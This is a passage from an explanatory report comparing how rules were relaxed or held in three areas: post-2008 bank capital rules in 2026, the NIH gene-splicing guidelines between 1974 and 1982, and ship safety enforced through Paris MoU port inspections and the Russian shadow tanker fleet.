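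The American proposal of March 2026 settled less than Europeans had hoped. It contained no implementation deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out. Its contents also created a new reason to wait. In April Britain was reviewing the American and EU proposals before it finalised its own rules on trading models, according to Devasabai (2026), in *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*. (FRTB, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, is the name of the trading rules.)

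By May the European Commission was planning permanent changes to its trading rules to keep a level playing field with the United States, according to *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026). The EU granted banks temporary relief in June, but *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) found that the relief had done little to encourage banks to use their own models. In September, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) described the British regulator's difficulty in matching the American changes.

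The pressure to loosen also reached countries that had already adopted the trading rules. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which operate under those rules in Canada and Switzerland, think their regulators could still follow the softer American version, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026).

Barr warned in March that a weak American version could start a "race to the bottom". Events since partly support him. The United States moved first, largely for domestic reasons, and regulators elsewhere are adjusting to its rules. But most of the adjustments concern trading. The EU has kept the rest of the package in force, and Britain still plans to start most of its version in January 2027.

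### Did looser rules bring growth or risk?

Under Basel II, some banks began using their own risk models before others did, which let researchers study the effects of looser rules directly. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined German corporate loans and found that banks using their own models held less capital against those loans and lent more than banks that kept the standard formulas. Their loans defaulted more often than the models had predicted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that loan officers knew the risk was greater than the models estimated.

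Studies find that tighter capital rules reduce lending and can slow companies' growth. In 2011 European regulators told a group of large banks to raise their capital ratios. Reint Gropp and colleagues found that these banks mostly cut lending instead of raising new equity, and that companies that depended on them invested less and grew more slowly. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek studied Britain between 1998 and 2007, when the FSA set different requirements for different banks. Banks lent less when their requirements rose, and branches of foreign banks, which were exempt from those requirements, replaced about a third of the lost lending. The competitiveness argument therefore has some support, though most of the lost lending did not move to foreign rivals.

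A cut in lending is bad for growth only if the lost loans were worth making and crises are rare or do little damage. In 2010 the Basel Committee estimated that raising capital by one percentage point of risk-weighted assets, from 7% to 8%, would lower the yearly chance of a banking crisis from about 4.6% to 3.0%. It valued each percentage-point reduction in that chance at 0.2% to 0.6% of national output a year, depending on how long the damage from a crisis lasts. The 1.6-point reduction would therefore be worth roughly 0.3% to 1% of output a year, compared with an estimated cost of 0.09% in lost output.

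The gain shrinks as capital rises, so the case for going from 13% to 14% is much weaker. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated in 2017 that the best level of capital for the United States is between 13% and 26% of risk-weighted assets. The largest American banks are near the bottom of that range, which makes a cut hard to defend on this evidence, but the range is too wide to settle a dispute over a 5% change.

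Òscar Jordà and colleagues studied 17 rich countries since 1870 and found that better-capitalised banking systems were no less likely to have a financial crisis, but their economies recovered faster afterwards. If that is right, capital does more to limit the damage from crises than to prevent them, and the Basel Committee's estimate exaggerates the benefit of prevention.

Some post-crisis rules probably were too costly. The leverage ratio treats a US Treasury bond like a risky loan, so a bank near its limit has a reason to stop trading Treasuries just when investors need to sell them. The agencies gave this reason for the 2025 change in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). Bowman's point about less regulated lenders also has support. Greg Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60% of the growth in these lenders' share of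 American mortgages between 2007 and 2015 to bank regulation. Their finding supports regulating the other lenders as much as it supports relaxing bank rules.

Bowman made a broader but weaker claim for the cuts, that lowering the capital banks hold "would give them more money to deploy into the economy". Banks can already lend the money they hold as capital. A lower requirement lets a bank borrow more for each dollar its owners put in, and it can then lend more or pay more to its owners. Gayed, writing for investors, expects JPMorgan to turn the relief into higher shareholder payouts. *Courting Crisis*, written by a group of academics for Money and Banking, argued that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

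### How long the tightening lasted

In the United States, Congress passed its main post-crisis banking law in July 2010 and loosened part of it in May 2018. The push for stricter rules after Silicon Valley Bank failed was much shorter, and the strict proposal of July 2023 lasted 14 months before Barr revised it. The legal scholar John Coffee calls this pattern a "regulatory sine curve". After a crash, voters are angry and legislators act quickly. Later the public loses interest while banks keep lobbying, and each year without a crisis makes the rules look less necessary, even if they helped prevent one.

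Time also brings evidence about which rules work badly, so relaxing rules later need not be a mistake. Fed chair Jerome Powell used both ideas in Powell (2026), *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell*, saying that the post-crisis rules had made banks substantially more resilient and that almost two decades had passed since the crisis.

The basic level of capital has lasted best. Even after the proposed cuts, American banks would hold substantially more than before 2008, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the British banking system from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%, which is still far above what RBS held in 2007. Stress tests, surcharges for the largest banks and liquidity rules also survive, some in weaker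 form. All these measures were in force before the pressure to loosen became strong, and banks had already built their businesses around them. The 2017 package was not yet in force when that pressure grew, and nine years later at most part of it applies in the EU and none of it in Britain or the United States.

Supervision has weakened more than the written rules. Barr reported that the Fed had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. A regulator can make such cuts without publishing a proposal or asking for comments. The reports on Northern Rock and RBS had both criticised the FSA's supervision.

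The American package includes one lesson from 2023. Banks in Silicon Valley Bank's size group will have to count unrealised gains and losses on some of their bonds when they calculate capital. Barr supported this rule, which his own plan had included. But the rule covers only bonds that a bank says it might sell, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses were on bonds it had said it would keep.

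## Gene-splicing research: a relaxation that evidence also supported

In 1974 scientists agreed to stop some gene-splicing experiments, and by 1981 the US government had exempted most such work from its safety rules. Like bankers, scientists who wanted looser rules warned that other countries would get ahead. But they also had growing evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared, so it is harder to tell whether officials gave in to pressure or corrected a mistake.

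### From the pause to the guidelines

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, moves genes between species. A scientist uses an enzyme to cut open a small ring of bacterial DNA, inserts DNA from another organism, such as a frog, and puts the ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the added DNA each time it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Scientists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread an untreatable infection or genes from a cancer-causing virus.

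In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists worldwide to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could enter bacteria. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. They voted to resume most experiments with precautions. Four or five voted against, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). One was James Watson, who had helped to start the pause and now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

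The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four levels of risk and advised scientists to put off the most dangerous work, such as splicing genes for toxins. The plan included some relaxation, because protection was to be strictest at the beginning and scientists would revise the risk levels "upward or downward in the light of future experience".

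The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows inward through the whole laboratory |
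| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through glove ports |

The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight, and give the NIH data on its survival. The guidelines set a minimum level of both kinds of containment for each type of experiment.

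These rules did not bind companies without federal funding, because the NIH funds research and has no general power to regulate it. It could attach conditions to its grants, and other federal agencies that funded such research did the same. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients without authorisation, and the NIH penalised him through his grants.

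### Why Congress passed no law

In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend the guidelines to industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Some would have licensed laboratories, and the strictest would have stopped all the research until the government assessed the risks. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that two bills got through their committees, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

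Talbot, an NIH official, attributed the failure to disagreement over the bills' provisions. The historian Susan Wright put more weight on lobbying by biologists, whom she compares to an "affected industry" in *Molecular Politics* (1994). The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, also saw no need for a new regulator, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

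Congress also did not act on a milder bill in 1980 that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work. Companies could still follow the guidelines voluntarily, and by 1983 the NIH had registered safety committees at 51 companies.

### The relaxation, step by step

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Generally lower containment, and exemptions for experiments with the least apparent risk |
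| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments, many of which scientists now reported only to a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with other host cells, and further cuts in reporting to the NIH |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

The exemption of July 1981 was the largest step, because about 80% of gene-splicing studies used K-12.

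### Wright's case that interests drove the change

Wright's essay *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* argues that governments, companies and scientists settled the dispute by pressing their interests, "not through the resolution of technical problems". Much scientific uncertainty remained throughout, so the evidence alone could not have determined how far to relax the rules. Wright also argues that Asilomar made safety look like a technical matter for biologists to decide, which left other people with less say.

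Britain provides some support for this. Trade unions had seats on its advisory group on gene splicing, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. In Wright's account, concern about international competitiveness then overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged.

The timing is also consistent with commercial pressure. Scientists got bacteria to make a human hormone in 1977 and human insulin in 1978, and companies soon wanted to grow such bacteria in large tanks. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering. The NIH made its largest cuts in the rules over the next two years.

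*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) documents the fear of falling behind in more detail. At first it was mainly European. Charles Weissmann, a Swiss molecular biologist, recalled a colleague's suspicion that the Americans had got some interesting first results and were now using the pause to keep others out.

By late 1977 Europeans could use the same fear to press for weaker American rules. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, recommended much lower containment, and France drafted similar rules. A French and a Swedish scientist got approval to splice DNA from an adenovirus, which causes respiratory infections, in a P3 laboratory, while American rules required the stricter P4. EMBO's John Tooze argued for relaxation at an NIH hearing that December, and the New York Times reported that Europeans were already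 doing studies that Americans could not.

A month later, American and European virologists met at Ascot, in England, to reassess the risks of splicing virus DNA. They recommended much lower containment for most viruses, and the NIH adopted their advice with a few changes in December 1978. EMBO then argued that Europe should relax its rules too, because rules stricter than America's would put European scientists "at a disadvantage". American and European bank regulators have used similar reasoning to delay capital rules.

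This sequence is good evidence that rivalry led American officials to reconsider their rules on viruses. But they did so by reviewing the risk, and the review could have found that the rules were right.

### The scientific case

The evidence on K-12 was the strongest. Laboratories had grown the strain since the 1920s. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that it was harmless and that adding DNA could not make it cause disease. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had called for tighter restrictions in 1974, had reached much the same view that spring after trying to build a safer strain.

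Scientists at Asilomar had also feared that a random piece of animal DNA might make a bacterium produce something poisonous. Another discovery in 1977 was that many animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells remove before making a protein but bacteria generally cannot. An accidental poison was therefore less likely than they had feared, although a scientist could still design a gene that worked in bacteria.

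Participants at the Ascot meeting concluded that spliced virus DNA was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less so. Researchers then tested this with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. At the NIH, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues gave mice bacteria that carried the virus's DNA, and in 1979 they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. EMBO's version of the test used mouse cells grown in the laboratory. None of its spliced molecules was as infectious as ordinary polyoma DNA, and most were much less so.

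By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of spliced DNA copies, and Talbot wrote that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. That record supports the later relaxations better than the earlier ones, because officials in 1978 had seen only a few years of work, much of it under strict containment.

Wright objects that the meetings answered a narrower question than the public thought. The experts at Falmouth had good grounds for saying that K-12 would not start an epidemic. They knew less about whether it could pass its new genes to hardier gut bacteria, or harm a laboratory worker without spreading further. A New York Times editorial that July nevertheless had the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare After All".

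This is a fair criticism of how people used the Falmouth findings, but it does not show that the 1976 rules were right. Those rules rested on guesses about danger, as the Asilomar statement admitted. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to call for caution, was complaining that the NIH was relaxing them too slowly.

### Telling a retreat from a justified correction

When Watson called at Asilomar for an end to the pause, Singer asked him what had changed in the past six months. The same question is worth asking whenever officials relax a rule. If they did so because they learned something about the danger, the evidence should come before the decision. Britain's postponements of bank capital rules fail this test, since regulators justified them by uncertainty about other countries' plans, not by new evidence that banks were safer.

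Evidence available at the time partly supported the 1978 relaxation. The Falmouth and Ascot meetings preceded it but relied mainly on expert judgement and existing knowledge. Most of the direct testing came later. The NIH did not propose a formal programme to assess the risks until April 1979, and EMBO did not have the results of its polyoma experiment until 1980. By the time the NIH exempted K-12 in 1981, it had much better evidence.

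Many of the experts who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments, and the NIH funded research that it also policed. Tooze helped to organise the Ascot meeting after arguing for looser rules, and Britain's advisory group, which included union members, received no official invitation. The new rules for viruses therefore look more like a retreat than any other part of the 1978 revision, even though the polyoma results later supported them.

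Outsiders had more influence on the revision as a whole. The NIH sent its draft to more than 2,500 people, and the chief lawyer of its parent department chaired a public hearing. The NIH also enlarged its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had shown that people without scientific training could judge the issue. In 1976 the city halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and set up a citizens' board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. It was judging the strict 1976 guidelines, before they were relaxed.

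The best evidence that the NIH's committee exercised independent judgement is a vote it took in 1982. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell had proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Members who only wanted to please leading scientists would probably have accepted the voluntary code.

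It should also be possible to reverse a correction that proves wrong. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for changing them. The December 1978 revision let anyone propose a change, which the committee would discuss in public after at least 30 days' notice. But Cassata and de Chadarevian note that the same revision moved the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions, so the rules became harder to tighten than to loosen.

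Stricter rules also require laboratories equipped to follow them. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg had built a high-containment unit, and its council kept some P4 capacity even though nobody had asked to use the unit at that level by November 1980. The NIH never had to restore the old limits on K-12, so the hardest test of reversibility never came. It did extend its oversight to new risks, reviewing human gene therapy from the mid-1980s and adding containment rules for whole plants and animals in NIH (1994).

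By these tests, most of the relaxation was a justified correction, and foreign competition mainly affected its speed and the rules on viruses. The caution probably did little lasting damage to research. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that it set the work back two or three years at most. Walters was defending a system he had helped run, but the rapid growth of the field makes the estimate plausible.

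### What remained in force

In July 1996 the NIH proposed abolishing its advisory committee. After objections, *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), an NIH notice published that November, proposed keeping the committee in a changed role. The NIH replaced it only in 2019. The guidelines have lasted longer. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2022) says they are compulsory for every institution with NIH funding for gene-splicing research, and that some experiments need approval from both the NIH and a local committee before they begin. Researchers still need prior approval to give germs drug resistance that could make a disease harder to treat, or to splice genes for the most potent toxins. The 1974 pause covered both kinds of work. A company without NIH funding still does not have to follow the guidelines unless another law or contract requires it, although other agencies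 regulate many of the products it might sell.

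## Ship safety: how port inspections checked a race to the lowest standard

The NIH could enforce its gene-splicing rules only on institutions that wanted its money. European governments have had similar leverage over foreign merchant ships since 1982, because shipowners want to use European ports. Before then, many owners had avoided strict rules by registering their ships in countries with lax ones. Port inspections made this much less profitable for unsafe ships, although countries kept competing on taxes and wages. Inspectors can do far less about the tankers that now carry sanctioned Russian oil past Europe without stopping there.

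### Choosing a flag

Every merchant ship must be registered in a country and fly that country's flag. On the high seas, generally only that country may enforce rules on the ship. An owner who chooses a flag therefore also chooses a tax system, hiring rules for the crew, and an authority to check the hull and lifeboats.

An open registry accepts ships whose owners and crews have no connection with the country. Critics call its flag a "flag of convenience". American owners began moving ships to Panama between the world wars and to Liberia after 1945, for the low taxes and the freedom to hire cheap crews from anywhere. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions that campaigns against these flags, accepts that a more reputable flag can put an owner at a competitive disadvantage.

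*How to Sail a Sinking Ship* (Tenold and Ojala, 2017) reports that flags of convenience had about 6% of the world's merchant tonnage around 1950 and over 30% in 1980. By 2015, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands alone had almost 42%. The Marshall Islands has about 50,000 inhabitants, and an American company runs its registry from Reston, Virginia. Such a country earns fees from ships that may never visit it, and if one of them sinks, any oil it spills usually reaches another country's coast.

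### How traditional maritime states loosened their rules

Shipping meets the conditions for regulatory competition almost perfectly. A ship can leave the national economy on the day it is sold, whereas a factory bought by a foreign company stays where it is, along with most of its jobs. Owners in high-wage countries used the threat of ships leaving to lobby for looser crewing rules, and also asked for a "level playing field" with flags of convenience. The threat was credible, particularly after the oil price rises of the 1970s, when for more than a decade freight rates barely covered the cost of running a ship.

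Norway and Denmark responded in the late 1980s by opening second registers. A ship that traded only abroad could keep the national flag and employ foreign sailors at lower wages. Finland tried subsidies first, but by 1990 owners had moved almost 60% of its tonnage to foreign flags. It created a second register in 1991 despite fierce opposition from the seamen's unions. These governments were in effect giving up sailors' jobs to keep shipping companies' offices in the country. Most European countries later replaced ordinary profit taxes on shipping with a small charge per ton.

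These measures had mixed results. Finland's fleet kept shrinking, and the share of the world's fleet flying European flags fell from over half to about a fifth in 50 years. Asia's rise as a manufacturing centre explains part of that decline, so looser rules could not have prevented all of it.

The retreat mostly concerned wages and taxes, and it did not leave Norway and Denmark with unsafe fleets. Inspectors in European and Canadian ports detained only about 1.3% of the Norwegian and Danish ships they examined from 2023 to 2025. The greater danger came from registries that did not enforce the international safety rules at all.

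### From the Amoco Cadiz to the Paris Memorandum

A country can also set safety rules for foreign ships that enter its ports. In the 1870s British shipowners complained that a compulsory load line, which limits how deep a loaded ship may sit in the water, would handicap them against foreign rivals. In 1906 Britain applied its load line to foreign ships using its ports. This made compliance a condition of market access, as the EU's AI Act does for American developers.

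Several western European authorities agreed in 1978 to check working and living conditions on foreign ships. That March, as the agreement was about to take effect, the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, a German government account, also attributes the accident to poor monitoring of the ship's condition and inadequate crew training. According to the Paris MoU, the inspection body that grew out of the disaster, public anger led governments to write a broader agreement covering safety and pollution. Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding in January 1982, and inspections under it began that July.

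The system now works as follows:

1. An inspector boards a foreign ship and checks its certificates, equipment and working conditions against international conventions. The ship gets no exemption if its flag state never ratified them.
2. The inspector orders the owner to repair any defects. If they are serious, the port detains the ship until the owner has dealt with them.
3. The result goes into a shared database, so a ship with a bad record in Marseille cannot start afresh in Rotterdam.
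4. The database gives each ship a risk rating based on its type, age, flag, operator and record, among other things. The riskiest ships are due for inspection every five to six months and the safest every two to three years.
5. Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from ports throughout the region.

The Memorandum was weaker at first. Each country promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, whereas members now commit to inspecting every ship in the top priority group, according to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. The Memorandum is an agreement between maritime authorities, not a treaty, but the EU made inspections a legal duty for its members in 1995. It tightened the rules again after two more tankers broke up off its coasts, the Erika in 1999 and the Prestige in 2002.

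### How a lax flag costs money

The Paris authorities publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on three years of results for every flag with at least 30 inspections. They start from a detention rate of 7% and allow a margin for chance. Liberian ships had 6,319 inspections and 276 detentions from 2023 to 2025. A 7% rate would have meant about 442 detentions. With the margin, Liberia qualified for the white list because it had no more than 408, and it would have been on the black list with more than 476.

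| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

These figures come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They also show that the white list is not very demanding, since Panama is on it with a detention rate more than four times Norway's and well above the regional average of about 4%.

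A ship can get the lowest risk rating only if its flag is on the white list and the flag state has undergone an international audit. A black-listed flag raises the ship's risk score. A ship in the riskiest group that regularly visits the region can expect about six inspections in three years, while one in the safest group may have only one. Each inspection takes up the crew's time and may end in detention. A tanker that earns $40,000 a day would lose $200,000 in income during a five-day detention, before repairs and port fees. A cheap flag can therefore cost an owner more than it saves, and a registry that wants to keep such customers has a reason to remove its worst ships.

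### Did ships become safer?

Inspectors detained ships in about 9% of inspections in 2001 and about 3% in 2010. The rate was 2.99% in 2019, rose to 4.27% in 2022 and was still 4.18% in 2025, when 16,474 inspections led to 688 detentions and 19 bans. The Paris MoU found no single type of defect behind the increase and warned that standards might be slipping. But detention rates are an imperfect measure of safety, because they also rise when inspectors get better at choosing bad ships to inspect.

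Losses have fallen more clearly. The insurer Allianz counted more than 200 large ships lost a year in the early 1990s and 27 in 2024, although the world fleet had grown. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to nine in the 1980s and two in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, an organisation that helps shipowners respond to spills.

Port inspections cannot explain all of this. The largest fall in spills came in the 1980s, when the Paris system was new and covered only one region. New pollution rules, better navigation and, later, double hulls also helped. The mutual insurers that cover about 90% of the world's tonnage can send their own surveyors and refuse to pay for a ship that breaks international standards. They already had a financial reason to do this before 1982, though shared inspection records probably help them identify bad risks.

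The Tokyo MOU, one of eight regional systems modelled on the Paris MOU, credits its inspections with reducing accidents in Asia and the Pacific. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* cites a strong correlation between casualty and detention rates. This is weak evidence that inspections reduce accidents, because better ships would lower both rates even if inspections had no effect.

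DeSombre (2006) concludes in *Flagging Standards* that the result was a race to the middle. Open registries raised their standards under pressure from ports, unions and trade restrictions, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat when they created second registers. Barrows's (2009) chapter on shipping safety regulation has a more optimistic title, *Racing to the Top . . . at Last*.

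The economist Guillaume Vuillemey found that owners had become better at avoiding responsibility in other ways. Many put each ship in a separate company, so victims of an accident may find little to claim beyond the wreck. Some switch a ship to a "last-voyage flag" before scrapping it, which lets them avoid disposal rules. This is compatible with DeSombre's finding, because a port inspector can see a broken fire door but can't tell whether a company will pay for a spill ten years later.

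The large open registries are the best evidence that inspections changed the competition between flags. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands kept their low taxes and huge fleets, but their ships now pass inspection often enough for the white list, so safety improved without ships having to return to European flags.

### Why inspections worked

A cargo ship has to enter a port to earn money, and few owners could give up every port from Portugal to Finland. Joint action also kept the ports from losing traffic to each other. If Rotterdam alone had been strict, some ships would have gone to Antwerp.

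Inspectors could also see many of the defects that mattered, such as missing lifeboats or faulty fire doors. Other defects were harder to see. Inspectors examined the Erika several times in the years before the ship sank, but serious corrosion was hidden inside its tanks.

A port can also detain a ship without winning a lawsuit or persuading Liberia to prosecute anyone, and the owner bears most of the cost. Because the owner can end the detention by making the repairs, governments can detain ships often without starting a diplomatic dispute.

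### Tankers that avoid the inspectors

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil, and a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers grew to carry it. *Flags of inconvenience*, a report by the energy research group CREA, identified 590 such ships that carried Russian oil between January 2024 and September 2025. Their owners and insurers are outside the countries that imposed the restrictions.

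These tankers often pass through European waters without calling at a port, which the Paris MoU says puts them outside its inspection system. They load in Russia, whose membership in the MoU the other authorities suspended in May 2022. Most of the crude goes to China and India, which belong to similar inspection systems but want the oil, so they have little reason to delay its delivery.

Sanctions also removed part of the incentive to keep a ship safe, because market-access conditions only influence companies that still have access to lose. Threatening to ban a tanker from European ports has no effect if sanctions already keep it out.

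Many established registries gave in to Western pressure. Barbados and Palau removed all the sanctioned shadow tankers from their registers, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds, according to CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026). But six registries that had flagged no Russian oil tankers before the invasion had 162 shadow vessels between them by September 2025. Other owners used false flags. In the summer of 2025, some tankers began flying the flag of Malawi, which has no ship registry. Fraudsters had set up a website for a fake one and got themselves listed as a contact in the database of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. A false flag voids a ship's insurance, so taxpayers on the nearest coast may have to pay for a spill.

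A false flag also leaves a ship legally stateless, which gives other countries grounds to board it at sea. European forces used this power, and CREA credits detentions with cutting the number of shadow vessels under false flags from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026. Many owners moved their ships to Russia's register instead. These moves had slowed to three ships in June, but 86 more joined from the start of July to early October, according to Lloyd's List data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026).

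The change of flag makes the ships harder to board but no safer. In March 2026 a Russian gas carrier, the Arctic Metagaz, exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board. It drifted for more than a month, and Russia left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with it. But a government that registers a ship can no longer deny its connection to that ship. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) sees this as an advantage for Europe and argues for using access to European markets, finance and services to apply more pressure.

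Proving that a ship's flag is false does not always stop the ship. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports that on 13 November EU forces boarded the sanctioned tanker Midag in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false and let it sail on. CREA wants the EU to require proof of registration at narrow passages, which would partly substitute for inspection in port. But ships generally have a right to pass through international straits, and FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that Russian warships have begun escorting tankers on the route through the Danish straits and the English Channel.
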